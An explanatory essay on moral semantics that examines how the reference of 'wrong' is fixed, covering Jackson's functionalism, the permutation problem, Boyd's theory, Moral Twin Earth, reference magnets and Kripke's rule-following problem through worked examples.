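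Jackson hoped and believed that there would be a single mature folk morality. If there isn't, he would relativise the definition to moral communities, each made up of people who would converge on one mature morality starting from current folk morality. Suppose reflection would lead half of today's speakers to M and the other half to L. The surgeon's act would then be wrong in the first community's sense and not wrong in the second's, and members of the two who argued about it would be talking past each other. Jackson and Pettit accept this possible drawback. They point out that the two moralities would still overlap enough for real disagreement on many subjects, and that whether two people mean the same thing is an empirical question on any theory of moral language.

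Robinson thinks the problem is worse than this. If each of us already belongs to one of these future or hypothetical communities, then some present moral disputes are real and others only verbal, but nobody can tell which, because nobody knows what the communities are or who belongs to them. Ana, for example, recoils from the surgeon but clears him on reflection, so we can't tell which community she would end up in. If we don't belong to any particular community yet, then our moral words are indeterminate wherever the communities would differ, which is likely to be where people now disagree most deeply.

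Robinson also asks what counts as critical reflection. Ana's case showed that two reasonable courses of reflection could lead to different functions. Jackson says that critical reflection is by definition what any theory should undergo, but an investigator can't work out which course to follow from a definition that contains "should". Functionalists would have to describe the right kind of reflection and then show that today's speakers are committed to accepting its results. A general readiness to be corrected is not enough to show this. Robinson compares it to an author's admission in a preface that some claims in the book must be false, which doesn't withdraw any particular claim. Someone who expects her moral views to improve may likewise remain firmly committed to her present view of the surgeon. It is then hard to see why a verdict she might reach later should settle what she means now.

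### The permutation problem

A single mature folk morality might still fail to give "wrong" a single referent. Michael Smith raised this difficulty, which he called the permutation problem, in *The Moral Problem* (1994). Orange lies between red and yellow, for example, but if variables replace all three colour words, the resulting sentence stays true when we swap the colours assigned to the "red" and "yellow" variables. More than one assignment of referents may therefore satisfy a theory made up largely of connections among its own terms.

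The miniature theory has this problem. Its two terms can trade referents without making any of the three platitudes false:

| | First assignment | Second assignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Wrong" refers to | leaving more people dead than some alternative would (L) | killing someone as a means (M) |
| "Unjust" refers to | killing someone as a means (M) | leaving more people dead than some alternative would (L) |
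| Killing one person for organs that save five | unjust but not wrong | wrong but not unjust |
| Standing by while the trolley kills five | wrong but not unjust | unjust but not wrong |

The murder for an inheritance has both properties, and each property also occurs without the other. People tend to avoid acts that they believe have either one. M* can also take either place, so these three properties alone allow six assignments.

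The definition above doesn't distinguish between them. Under it, an act is wrong if it has X on *any* assignment that fits, so the surgeon's act and standing by would both be wrong, and by the same reasoning both would be unjust. No act could then be wrong without being unjust, which contradicts the second platitude. The usual remedy, as Robinson describes it, is to let the terms refer only if exactly one assignment fits, or fits near enough. On that rule, the miniature "wrong" refers to nothing, because more than one assignment fits.

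Jackson can reply that real folk morality is much richer. Adding the platitude that it is wrong to kill one patient for organs that save five would rule out L as the referent of "wrong" and leave four of the six assignments. Adding that it is wrong to kill one person as a means to save a million would also rule out M*. But he is entitled to these additions only if mature folk morality includes them, and the second might not survive debate.

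Some additions would help less than they seem to. It is also a platitude that wrongdoers deserve blame and that an act's being wrong is a reason not to do it, but "deserve" and "reason" are evaluative words, so they would have to become variables too and could shift along with the others. A clause about what people resent is safer if resentment can be described in purely psychological terms. Much therefore depends on which words stay fixed. In his course notes *Jackson—Week 6*, Brandom (2006) complains that Jackson never really says what makes a word descriptive. He thinks the theory amounts to the claim that *some* non-moral predicates and *some* theory would work, and he wonders how much content is left.

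Another possible reply uses Lewis's idea that some properties are reference magnets. Because they mark real divisions in the world, a word refers to one of them rather than to a gerrymandered property that fits its use equally well. This would count against M*, since nothing special happens at 1,000 lives, but it less clearly favours M over L. Smith now believes that the basic structure of the world supports a deontological morality, on which an act can be wrong even if it has the best results, although he thinks such a theory can be restated in terms of outcomes. If he is right and that structure acts as a magnet, the referent would probably be closer to M. But Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, says he is tempted by the idea of magnets, though not committed to it. He also concedes that folk moral thinking may be more diverse than he imagined in 1994, which would make a single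 mature folk morality less likely.

If none of this singles out one assignment, Jackson and Pettit can accept some indeterminacy, and they say there may be some. "Wrong" would then clearly apply to the murder for an inheritance, but there might be no fact about whether it applies to the surgeon.

### Boyd's theory and the word "water"

Jackson and Pettit asked what could fix the meaning of "wrong" if people's beliefs did not. For "water", the standard answer is that the stuff itself does. People talked about water for thousands of years before anyone knew that it was H₂O, and many of their beliefs about it were false. Robinson imagines a man who thinks it a conceptual truth that water puts out fire. The man's belief is false, because nitrate film makes its own oxygen and keeps burning underwater, but it is still a belief about water. Hilary Putnam imagined a distant planet whose lakes and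 taps contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemistry, XYZ. Most philosophers agree with him that "water" refers to XYZ when the planet's inhabitants use the word and to H₂O when we do, even if neither side knows any chemistry.

Boyd treats moral words similarly. He thinks "good" rigidly designates a natural property but isn't synonymous with any description of it, just as "water" isn't synonymous with "H₂O". He can therefore answer Moore's open question argument much as Yudkowsky does. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord takes a related approach in *Good on Twin Earth*, arguing that there are moral kinds comparable to natural kinds. On his view, people's beliefs don't determine which acts belong to a moral kind, so people with very different moral outlooks can still disagree.

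Boyd's account of the link between word and property, however, differs from the standard causal theory, on which someone first gives a thing its name and others pass the name on, each intending to use it for the same thing. For Boyd, the link consists in the ways people gain knowledge. Roughly, a term refers to a property if causal mechanisms tend, over time, to make what people say with the term approximately true of that property. Geirsson (2005), in *Moral Twin-Earth and Semantic Moral Realism*, quotes Boyd's examples of such mechanisms. People have fairly accurate ways of recognising instances in easy cases, they teach one another approximately true beliefs, and they defer to experts. When these conditions hold, the property regulates the use of the term.

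The clause about a tendency matters because present usage may better fit a property that the word doesn't refer to. Suppose 80% of what people now say with "wrong" would be true if the word referred to L's property, and 70% if it referred to M's. As people learn more facts, argue and correct each other, the figure for L tends to fall to 70% and the figure for M tends to rise to 95%. If killings of people as a means cause these corrections, then on Boyd's theory "wrong" refers to M's property, even though present usage fits L's better.

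A tendency can also exist without taking effect, as a match tends to light when struck but won't if it is wet. This is how a whole community can be wrong for centuries. Many societies accepted slavery and the divine right of kings, and Boyd explains this partly by self-interest and other biases that kept people from discovering what they could have learned through their own ways of thinking. When slaveholders said that slavery was not wrong, they were still talking about wrongness, but what they said about it was false.

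Boyd limits how wrong they could be by requiring that users of the term have enough access to the property for their knowledge of it to grow. Väyrynen, in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, explains this epistemic condition: "good" refers to moral goodness only if at least some people are, in ordinary circumstances, fairly good at finding out what is morally good, and their use of the word reflects this. They need some roughly true beliefs to start from and roughly reliable methods. In Boyd's view, Newton's followers met this condition for mass and energy, though they were badly wrong about space and time. If speakers had no such starting point for wrongness, their word "wrong" would refer to something else or to nothing, so they would not be hopelessly mistaken about wrongness.

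Geirsson (2003), in *Moral Twin Earth*, objects that the features that regulate our use of a word may be superficial. Suppose explorers find animals that look exactly like tigers but turn out to be reptiles. The stripes and the shape regulate our use of "tiger", so Geirsson thinks Boyd would have to call the reptiles tigers, which seems wrong. But Geirsson's restatement of the theory leaves out the tendency over time. Zoologists would soon find that much of what they say about tigers, such as that they suckle their young, is false of the reptiles, and people would come to use the word only for the mammals. The objection is more worrying for moral words, because there are no comparable experts to correct our use of them. For example, Ana's recoil from the surgeon might be a response to killing as a means, or merely to knives and blood.

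The investigator therefore needs to know which influences on usage are distortions. Self-interest is relatively easy to test for by asking whether people's verdicts change when they have nothing to gain. But Ana already has nothing to gain from condemning the surgeon, so this test doesn't show whether her recoil is a distortion. If her recoil is a way of recognising wrongness, it is part of the mechanism that ties her word to M's property. If it is a bias, removing it may move her usage towards L. Boyd expects further moral reasoning to settle the question, but the investigator still needs a way to tell whether that reasoning has corrected Ana or misled her.

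### Choosing between L, M and M*

For Jackson, the choice between L and M depends on whether the condemnation of the surgeon would survive criticism. A poll showing that most people condemn him wouldn't settle this, since the majority view might not be part of mature folk morality. The choice between M and M* depends on whether people would ever agree about killing one person to save a thousand or more. If they wouldn't, both may remain candidates under the theory, unless simplicity counts in M's favour. An investigator would also need to know whether everyone would end up with the same morality.

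Boyd's theory requires a causal history of the word "wrong". The abolition of slavery does not help us choose among the three functions, because none of them takes slavery into account. We need to know how opinion changes about cases where L and M give different verdicts. If societies that used to sacrifice a few people to save many tended to give up the practice as they learned more, even when more people died as a result, that would be evidence for M, whereas a growing willingness to make such sacrifices would be evidence for L. The historian would have to rule out fashion and self-interest as causes of the change.

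M and M* are much harder to separate in this way. If one statement in a hundred concerns a case with 1,000 or more lives at stake, the proportions of statements true of the two properties can differ by at most one percentage point, and Boyd asks only for approximate truth. He could argue that killing as a means plays the causal role and that the threshold in M* plays none. Or he could say that "wrong" partially refers to both, as he has suggested "good" might if there turned out to be incommensurable ways for human beings to flourish. If inquiry led one society towards M and another towards L, and bias didn't explain the difference, his theory would allow that their words refer to different properties. The Moral Twin Earth thought experiment challenges that result.

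## Can two communities judge differently and still mean the same by "wrong"?

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons reject Boyd's theory because it could give "wrong" different referents in two societies that seem to disagree. In papers that began around 1990, they imagined Moral Twin Earth, a planet much like ours whose inhabitants speak a language that sounds just like English. The twins use "good", "right" and "wrong" to evaluate actions, people and institutions. They normally act on their moral judgements and give them particular weight when deciding what to do. Visitors from Earth would take the twins' moral words to mean the same as their own.

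The visitors would also notice that the twins apply these words by different principles. In the story, a consequentialist property, such as producing the most happiness, regulates the use of moral words on Earth. On Moral Twin Earth, a deontological property does, such as conforming to Kant's categorical imperative, which requires acting only on principles one could will everyone to act on. Geirsson (2014), in *Moral Twin Earth, Intuitions, and Kind Terms*, reports that in a 2009 version Horgan and Timmons attributed the difference partly to temperament. The twins might feel guilt more often and more intensely than we do, and feel less sympathy.

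L and M can stand in for the two principles. An Earthling says that the surgeon who saves five with one patient's organs did nothing wrong, and a twin says that he did. The argument then runs as follows:

1. If Boyd's theory is true, "wrong" refers to whatever property regulates its use in the speaker's community.
2. L's property regulates the use of "wrong" on Earth, and M's property regulates it on Moral Twin Earth.
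3. So if Boyd's theory is true, the word refers to different properties on the two planets.
4. Two people disagree about whether an act is "wrong" only if their words refer to the same property.
5. The Earthling and the twin disagree about the surgeon.
6. So Boyd's theory is false.

An example in *Moral Kombat* illustrates the fourth premise. Sonya says policies promoting gender inequality are wrong, and Kano, who comes from another world, says they are not. If they mean different things by "wrong", Sonya has asserted some proposition P and Kano has denied a different one, Q, so both could be right.

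The fifth premise rests on an intuition. Horgan and Timmons consider two descriptions of the planets. On the first, "wrong" has a different meaning on each planet, as most philosophers say of "water" in Putnam's story. On the second, the word has one meaning and the planets differ in moral belief and theory. Horgan and Timmons find the second description far more natural, presumably because the word has the same practical role in both places.

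They regard the story as a recipe for constructing objections to almost any theory on which moral properties are natural properties, and in *Analytical moral functionalism meets moral twin earth* (2009) they used it against Jackson. If the two planets' moral opinions would mature into different theories, Jackson's definition gives "wrong" a different referent on each. Jackson and Pettit already accept that separate moral communities might talk past each other in this way. The recipe also works against the view that "wrong" refers to the function in the speaker's own head. The resulting objection is Chappell's, with planets in place of Bob and Sally.

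### Would the two planets stay apart?

Horgan and Timmons describe how people on the two planets use their words now, but reference on Boyd's theory depends on what that usage is developing toward. Väyrynen argues that this is enough to defend the theory, however that usage develops.

Moral reasoning might make the two planets' judgements converge by leading the Earthlings towards M, the twins towards L, or both towards some third property. If the convergence isn't luck, Boyd can say that one property was regulating both words all along and that the Earthlings and the twins disagreed about it. His theory then agrees with the intuition.

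Now suppose that they would never converge, even without self-interest and other biases. A moral realist has to say that at most one planet is getting closer to the truth about wrongness. Väyrynen asks how the other could have gone astray and finds three possibilities:

- "wrong" has a different practical role there;
- its people began with too many false beliefs for their reasoning to correct;
- their methods of moral reasoning are less reliable.

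Horgan and Timmons produced the intuition by stipulating that the practical role was the same on both planets, so the intuition loses its basis if the role differs. It is hard to imagine people on either planet starting with hopelessly bad moral beliefs. Both planets contain killings as a means and acts that leave more people dead than necessary, whereas Earth contains no XYZ. Many acts, such as the murder for an inheritance, have both properties, so the two planets' early beliefs about wrongness should overlap a good deal. If people on one planet did start with beliefs so bad that they could never recover, Väyrynen thinks it would no longer be clear that they were talking about wrongness. He thinks the same about unreliable methods, since people whose reasoning leads away from the truth about goodness may be reasoning well about something else. Horgan and Timmons stipulate that people on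 both planets use the same reliable methods equally well, but on Boyd's theory their beliefs ought to converge.

One might object that Earthlings and the twins could both get better at judging acts like the murder without ever coming closer to agreement about the surgeon. Väyrynen replies that they wouldn't fully agree even about the murder. Earthlings think it would not have been wrong if it had been the only way to save five lives, and the twins think it still would have been. So at least one group is missing part of the truth about the murder, even though their verdicts on it match.

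This reply is convincing about practical role but less so about methods. If Bob settles moral questions by consulting what he takes to be God's word, and Sally thinks that method worthless, hardly anyone would conclude that they are talking about different things. Or suppose a twin settles moral questions by reading tea leaves, but condemns the surgeon, refuses to speak to him and urges everyone else to do the same. She still seems to disagree with an Earthling who defends him. If practical role alone is enough to support the intuition that they disagree, Boyd's theory does not obviously explain it, since on that theory a word refers through people's ways of gaining knowledge.

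### Is the intuition evidence?

Dowell (2014), in *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth*, grants that people have the intuition but denies that it is evidence about meaning. She first changes the story by calling the twins' word "W" instead of "wrong". Linguists usually treat the "bank" that holds money and the "bank" beside a river as two words because their meanings differ, so saying that the twins use the word "wrong" assumes that they mean what we mean. The question is then whether English speakers can tell, from a description of how a foreign people use "W", that it means the same as "wrong".

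Putnam's story about water is different because speakers only have to decide whether a word of their own language, "water", applies to XYZ. If competence with a word includes an implicit grasp of what makes the word apply, their decision is evidence about its meaning. But someone could have that grasp of "wrong" without knowing which similarities between English and another language make two words synonymous. Nobody would expect an ordinary speaker who can talk about elms to know this about "elm". Children learn moral words early, and Dowell thinks it implausible that they need a field linguist's skills to do so.

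She also doubts that competence includes even the implicit grasp. The average child has learned about 60,000 words by the end of high school, roughly ten a day, and many of them from a single encounter. A blind child may recognise water by taste and feel, and expect to find it in bathtubs and sippy cups, while a sighted child who lives by the sea will recognise it in other ways. Both can talk about water, even though either child's methods would fail in a different enough environment.

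Dowell prefers an account based on the philosopher Ruth Millikan's work, in which a word's meaning depends on what has kept people using it. Millikan's simplest example is the beaver, which splashes the water with its tail to warn other beavers. Most splashes are false alarms, but a splash still represents danger, because taking cover helps the other beavers only when there is danger. Likewise, "wrong" would refer to whatever explains its past success in helping people communicate and coordinate. If L's property explains that success on Earth and M's explains it on the other planet, the two words refer to different properties, and the feeling that the two peoples disagree is mistaken.

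Horgan and Timmons assume that competent speakers have an intuitive mastery of the norms of meaning. In *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth* (2015), they defend the intuition that Earthlings and twins disagree against Jorn Sonderholm, who had tried to debunk it with an explanation that a follower of Boyd could accept. They argue, by inference to the best explanation, that we should trust these intuitions when we assess Boyd's theory. *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* (2014) discusses several other critics, who recommend that realists reject the intuition and accept that Earthlings and twins do not disagree.

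Dowell's argument is persuasive about speakers on distant planets but leaves a problem about speakers of English. Suppose L's property regulated how half of all English speakers use "wrong" and M's property regulated how the other half use it. Bob, who is in the first half, says that the surgeon did something wrong, and Sally, who is in the second, answers, "No, he didn't." Both are speaking English, and linguists treat competent speakers' judgements about when such a reply is appropriate as evidence. A theory that implies Sally's "No" is out of place would have to explain why it seems appropriate.

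Her argument also creates a problem for Boyd's opponents. Several of them support their own theories by pointing out that, on these theories, the twins disagree with us. If the intuition that the twins disagree with us is worthless as evidence, these opponents lose that support.

### Disagreeing with different referents

Another way to resist the argument is to reject the fourth premise and hold that two people can disagree even if their words refer to different properties. David Plunkett and Tim Sundell defended this view in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (2013). In *Moral disagreement and moral semantics*, Khoo and Knobe give everyday examples of disagreement between people whose claims don't exclude each other. In one, Cody says, "Let's get a coffee," and Sally says, "No, let's get a beer." Neither has said anything true or false. In another example,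 Cody says that John ate some of the cookies and Sally says, "No, John ate all of the cookies." If she is right, then strictly speaking so is he, but she is rejecting his suggestion that some were left.

The exchange about the surgeon could be like this. Perhaps the twin wants people to shun the surgeon, the Earthling wants them to leave him alone, and each uses "wrong" to argue for what they want. On Khoo and Knobe's own theory, the speakers make incompatible proposals for changing the context of their conversation. Geirsson looks for the conflict in the meaning of the word. For Putnam, the meaning of "water" includes more than its referent, such as that water is a liquid and that people think of it as colourless and tasteless. If the meaning of "wrong" also has several components, speakers on the two planets could share one of them and disagree because of it, even though the referents differ.

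Khoo and Knobe present evidence that ordinary speakers recognise this kind of disagreement. They built on a 2011 experiment by Sarkissian and colleagues, in which participants read about Dylan, who buys a knife and tests its sharpness by stabbing a random passer-by. An American student calls this morally wrong, and a second speaker calls it permissible. Depending on the participant, the second speaker was another American student, a member of a warrior culture in the Amazon, or an extraterrestrial with a radically different psychology. Participants tended to agree that at least one speaker had to be mistaken when both were students. Their answers were near the midpoint of the scale for the Amazonian, and they tended to reject the claim for the extraterrestrial.

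In their own first experiment, Khoo and Knobe gave a similar story to 248 people recruited online. Someone says that Dylan did nothing morally wrong, and Jim, who overhears, replies, "No, Dylan did do something morally wrong." Some participants said whether at least one of the two judgements must be incorrect, and others answered a question about disagreement. Across the series of experiments, people tended to say that speakers from very different backgrounds disagreed but that neither had to be incorrect.

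The participants' answers can be informative even if they are wrong. Khoo and Knobe imagine asking people about two speakers in different places. One says that the speed of light "here" is 186,000 miles per second, and the other says that "here" it is not. People who think that both could be correct are mistaken about physics, but their answer shows that they understand the word "here".

These results weaken the inference from disagreement to shared reference. If Horgan and Timmons need the intuition that either the Earthling or the twin must be mistaken, the results also suggest that many people lack it. But none of the stories quite matches Moral Twin Earth. The stories don't specify what regulates the extraterrestrials' use of "wrong" or whether the word has the same practical role for them, and Horgan and Timmons's twins are much more like us than the extraterrestrials are. Some participants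 may also have believed that morality varies between cultures. Khoo and Knobe point out that certain relativist theories predict exactly the pattern that Sarkissian and colleagues found.

Other experiments test the comparison with water. In *Water is and is not H2O*, Tobia, Newman and Knobe (2017) conclude from four studies that people do not share the standard intuition about Putnam's planet. People seem to have two criteria for what counts as water, one based on superficial features and one on deeper causal properties. Wisdom (2021), in *A dose of reality for moral twin earth*, also found that English speakers' intuitions about natural-kind terms are less uniform than Horgan and Timmons require. This weakens the contrast Horgan and Timmons draw between "water" and "wrong", but it doesn't help Boyd much, because the numbered argument doesn't mention water and the water case was much of what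 made a causal theory of "wrong" attractive.

If the fourth premise is false, an investigator also can't infer from Bob and Sally's disagreement about abortion that a single judgement function determines the reference of "wrong" for both of them.

### Practical role and reference magnets

Philosophers who trust the intuition can build a theory of reference around it. The theory has to explain a claim that Williams, in *Normative Reference Magnets*, calls referential stability. The claim is that, necessarily, anyone who has a concept with a certain practical role is thinking about moral wrongness, whatever else they believe. His two communities are Utilitas, whose citizens blame people for failing to produce as much pleasure as they could have, and Kantopia, whose citizens blame people for acting on principles they could not will as a general law. A Utilitas citizen says it isn't wrong to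 kill an innocent person to save many lives, and a Kantopian says it is. If referential stability holds, both are thinking about moral wrongness, so one of them is mistaken.

Ralph Wedgwood's *Conceptual Role Semantics for Moral Terms* (2001) is an early attempt to derive the reference of moral words from how people use them. Logical words show how this could work. Someone who understands "and" will infer "A" from "A and B", "B" from "A and B", and "A and B" from "A" and "B" together. Only one way of assigning truth and falsity to "A and B" makes all these inferences valid, so the inferences determine what "and" contributes to a sentence. Wedgwood's first suggestion for "wrong" was that judging an act wrong leads a person to judge that not doing it is better, all things considered. He also considered weaker versions, on which wrongness can be outweighed. A speaker can make this transition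 whether she judges by L or by M, as a theory of shared reference requires. But which property makes it a good transition depends on which acts it really is better not to do, and we can't learn that from the transition itself.

Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson's *Reference Magnetism as a Solution to the Moral Twin Earth Problem* (2016) relies instead on Lewis's reference magnets, properties that are especially eligible to be referred to. The right interpretation of a community best balances making what people say true with assigning eligible properties to their words. Lewis seems to have measured eligibility by how easily a property can be defined in terms of microphysical ones, and by that measure wrongness would have low eligibility. Dunaway and McPherson therefore treat the basic properties of any serious science as fully eligible, and they regard moral theory as one of those sciences.

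Some invented scores show how this would work. Suppose that M is the true moral theory, that the citizens of Utilitas judge by L, and that a third community consists of egoists, who think an act is wrong when another available act would serve the agent's own interests better.

| Community | Candidate referent | Fit with usage | Eligibility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitas | L's property | 90 | 10 | 100 |
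| Utilitas | M's property | 70 | 50 | 120 |
| Egoists | failing to maximise self-interest | 90 | 50 | 140 |
| Egoists | M's property | 60 | 50 | 110 |

In Utilitas, the eligibility of M's property outweighs its poorer fit with usage, so "wrong" refers to the property Kantopians are talking about. Williams offers the egoists as a counterexample. Self-interest may well have a basic role in economics or psychology. If so, the egoists' favoured property is just as eligible as M's and fits their usage better, so their word "wrong" refers to a failure of self-interest. Dunaway and McPherson could deny that this property is basic to any serious science, but other properties would raise the same difficulty. One eligible property that some community might mistake for wrongness is enough for a counterexample.

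In 2006, Mark van Roojen suggested a different repair, on which properties are eligible relative to a discipline, so people doing ethics need not be referring to a property that matters in economics. Schroeter and Schroeter object that whether someone is doing ethics or economics already seems to depend on what they are thinking about, which is what the theory was supposed to explain.

### Williams's derivation

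Williams begins with the interpretation of a whole person. We can assign beliefs and desires to someone in countless ways, and he holds that the correct assignment is the one that best accounts for how she is disposed to act, given her experience. The assignment must do more than make her consistent and good at choosing means to her ends, because Lewis showed that every sensible interpretation has a deviant counterpart. The counterpart matches it about her immediate surroundings but makes her agnostic about, and indifferent to, everything further away.

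In Williams's view, the correct interpretation also makes her as responsive as possible to good reasons. Suppose she has examined 500 emeralds, found them all green, and now expects the rest to be the same. We could interpret her as believing that all emeralds are green, or as believing that they are all "grue", meaning either green and first observed before a certain date or blue and first observed after it. If her evidence gives her reason to believe only that all emeralds are green, then, other things equal, that is what she believes.

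For moral concepts he assumes a role that involves blame. Judging an act to be W makes a person blame whoever did it, unless there is an excuse, and judging that it isn't W prevents her from blaming them. Now take a citizen of Utilitas who judges that Harry's cheating in an exam was W and that his tactical voting was not. The derivation runs as follows:

1. Her concept W has the blame role. She blames Harry for cheating and doesn't blame him for his vote.
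2. The correct interpretation is the one that makes her most responsive to reasons overall.
3. That interpretation is also the one that makes the link between her W-judgements and her blame most responsive to reasons.
4. A person who responds to reasons would blame Harry directly on judging that he had acted wrongly without excuse. Judging that his act had some other feature would not directly make her blame him, unless that feature entails wrongness.
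5. Such a person would refrain from blame on judging that his act was not wrong. Judging that it lacked some other feature would not directly make her refrain, unless wrongness entails that feature.
6. So her concept W refers to moral wrongness.

The fourth step rules out failure to produce the most pleasure. If the Kantians are right, an act can fail in that way without being wrong, so it would make no sense for her to blame people directly on that ground, even though she is a convinced utilitarian. The fifth step rules out properties that are too narrow, such as being deceptive for one's own advantage, because an act may lack that property and still deserve blame for some other reason.

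The same steps apply to a Kantopian, so both communities are thinking about wrongness. Williams adopts the Kantian theory as a working assumption. On this theory, wrongness is the property of violating the categorical imperative, so the people of Utilitas are often mistaken. He invites readers who prefer another moral theory to use that one instead. Suppose, for simplicity, that the people of Utilitas judge the following two cases as L does and Kantopians judge them as M does.

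| True moral theory | What "wrong" refers to in both communities | Who is mistaken about killing one for organs that save five? | Who is mistaken about killing one as a means to save a million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | L's property | Kantopia | Kantopia |
| M | M's property | Utilitas | Utilitas |
| M* | M*'s property | Utilitas | Kantopia |

The derivation is valid in each row, and how the two communities use the word doesn't determine which row is right. Williams acknowledges this. He wants to explain why people with different moral opinions are talking about the same thing, and for that he need only assume that some property is wrongness. But an investigator who wants to know whether "wrong" refers to M's property would have to do moral philosophy before she could apply the theory, even if she had recorded every verdict and every episode of blame on both planets.

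Williams's theory does have an advantage over the view that "wrong" refers to the function in the speaker's own head. On that view, Ana's statement "Murder isn't wrong" was true once she had taken the pill. On Williams's theory, if she still blames people for what she judges wrong and still reasons about it in an ordinary way, the word refers to what it did before, so her statement is false (assuming that murder is wrong).

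Blame may not be essential either. Björnsson and McPherson's imaginary society, whose members respond to wrongs with contempt and shame, could have a word for wrongness too, provided that contempt is an appropriate response to wrong acts and no others. But the premises about blame are supposed to hold for everyone who responds to reasons, whatever they want. Williams notes that Boyd, who thinks moral reasons depend on aims deeply rooted in human nature, would reject this. If Boyd is right, the derivation guarantees a common referent only among people who share the relevant aim.

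Even with that settled, the third step can fail. Williams imagines Suzy, who blames people for doing what she judges to be W. She also has a basic, unshakeable disposition to infer that an act is W from the fact that it doesn't produce the most pleasure. If wrongness is violating the categorical imperative, no interpretation of W makes both her blame and her inference reasonable. If W means wrongness, her inference is unreasonable, and if it means failure to produce the most pleasure, her blame is. Williams concludes that her concept doesn't determinately refer to wrongness, and he restricts referential stability to exclude such cases.

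Williams is less willing to exclude Sarpek, who lives by a code of personal honour and blames Theresa for her kindness. If Sarpek's upbringing and experience justify his beliefs and his blame, he fits the derivation as well as anyone. If his moral beliefs are unreasonable as well as false, he may be like Suzy. If his beliefs are justified but his blame is not, Williams thinks that Sarpek cannot respond perfectly to reasons whatever he does, but that his word "wrong" still refers to wrongness. Which description is right is again a question for moral theory.

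Ordinary utilitarians differ from Suzy because they reached their view by thinking about cases and arguing with people they trust. Their inference from "this didn't produce the most pleasure" to "this was wrong" rests on a moral belief that they hold for reasons and could give up. Ana might be like either of them when she decides on reflection that the surgeon did nothing wrong. She may have weighed the arguments and come to accept L, or she may be unable to treat anything except the number of deaths as relevant. Suppose M is the true moral theory. Then her "wrong" refers to M's property if she has weighed the arguments, but may have no determinate referent if she hasn't. Her verdicts could be the same either way, so we couldn't tell from those alone.

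## Can a finite record of judgements single out one function?

Even if Ana never made a mistake, a great many functions would fit her verdicts. Suppose acts differ in only five ways that could matter: whether someone dies, whether the agent intends the death, whether the victim consents, whether the agent breaks a promise, and whether the act saves anyone else. If each feature is either present or absent, there are 2⁵ = 32 kinds of act. A judgement function returns "wrong" or "not wrong" for each kind, so there are 2³² functions, or about 4.3 billion.

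If Ana gives error-free verdicts on 20 kinds, 2¹² = 4,096 functions still fit. Each further answer halves that number, so we need 12 more answers, one for each kind she hasn't judged. The 20 verdicts don't make either answer more likely for any of those kinds, because 2,048 of the remaining functions return "wrong" for it and 2,048 return "not wrong".

Choosing between L, M and M* takes at most two questions. If Ana says that the surgeon did nothing wrong, the answer is L. If she condemns him, we ask about killing one person to save a million, and her reply decides between M and M*. The choice is this easy because we assumed at the start that only three functions were eligible, and nothing Ana said supports that assumption.

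A weaker assumption can also help a lot. Suppose wrongness depends on at most two of the five features, though we don't know which. Only 112 functions meet this condition, and the verdicts on the 16 kinds of act with at most two of the features are enough to tell them apart. The verdicts on the other 16 kinds then follow.

Real acts have far more than five features. If we add whether the act takes place on a Tuesday, there are 64 kinds of act. A complete and error-free record for the other six days would still leave 4.3 billion functions, which differ only in what they return on Tuesdays. Ana would find it absurd that "wrong" might refer to a function that treats Tuesdays differently, but it is hard to say which facts about her exclude this.

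### Quus

Saul Kripke raised this difficulty about meaning in general in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out his argument and the main replies. In Kripke's example, someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 calculates that 68 + 57 is 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant quus, a function that gives the sum if both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. To use the word as she did before, she should then answer 5. Kripke agreed that the suggestion is crazy, but he thought that if it is false, some fact about her must make it false, and he argued that none of the obvious facts does. The sceptic grants her a perfect memory and complete knowledge of her own mind and behaviour, so the problem isn't a lack of evidence.

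M* relates to M much as quus relates to plus. Suppose Ana has condemned both the murder for an inheritance and the surgeon, but has never considered a case with 1,000 or more lives at stake. She now says that killing one person to save a million is wrong. The sceptic replies that by "wrong" she has always meant what M* returns, so she should have said "not wrong". Ana may answer that she was following a rule, never to kill anyone as a means. But she has only applied the words "as a means" to cases with fewer than 1,000 lives at stake, so what she meant by them may also change at that number. If she offers another rule to explain those words, the sceptic can reinterpret that rule as well.

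The moral version is harder to dismiss than the arithmetical one. Nobody would defend quus, but a thoughtful person could accept M* because they think killing is permissible when enough lives depend on it.

### What Ana would say

One natural reply is that Ana means M if she *would* condemn the killing that saves a million, even if no one has asked her. Kripke objected that a person's dispositions are finite. Most numbers are so large that she would die before taking them in, so her dispositions also fit a version of quus that differs from addition only for those numbers.

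Simon Blackburn answered that ordinary dispositions also extend to situations that will never arise. A glass would break if someone struck it on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before anyone got it there. Paul Boghossian replied that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri without changing in any way, whereas a person would need something like a brain the size of the universe to add the largest numbers. What she would do with that brain doesn't show what she is disposed to do with her own, just as the fact that she would beat Magnus Carlsen at chess with it doesn't show that she has the ability to become world champion.

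The finiteness of dispositions matters less for "wrong" than for "plus". Ana can understand "a million lives" in a second, so she may well have a disposition that separates M from M*. There could still be a rival function that differs from M only on acts that take more than a lifetime to describe, but that difference would hardly ever matter to anyone.

Mistakes are a more serious problem, because people have dispositions to make them. In the encyclopedia's example, Smith always forgets to carry and answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. If her dispositions determine what she means by "plus", she means addition without carrying, and 28 is correct. Suppose Ana condemns the surgeon when the story mentions blood and clears him when it doesn't. A simple dispositional theory implies that her word "wrong" refers to a function that depends on whether the story mentions blood, and that she has made no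 mistake.

Jared Warren (2020) therefore counts only dispositions that are stable in normal situations, where nothing such as drink or exhaustion interferes with the person's thinking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this doesn't exclude the possibility that the person means some quus-like function and answers wrongly even when clear-headed. Warren could reply that this isn't a real possibility, because on his account meaning addition just is having the disposition. That seems reasonable for arithmetic, where people who are sober and rested seldom keep making the same mistake. It is less convincing for ethics, because slaveholders were often sober and rested, yet most people now think they were wrong about slavery.

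Kripke's own solution, which he attributed to Wittgenstein, appeals to agreement with other speakers. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains, we can judge that someone means green by "green" if her use of the word agrees with ours. This test works well for "plus", because nearly everyone gives the same answers to sums. But English speakers agree about the murder for an inheritance and disagree about the surgeon, so the test fails where L and M differ.

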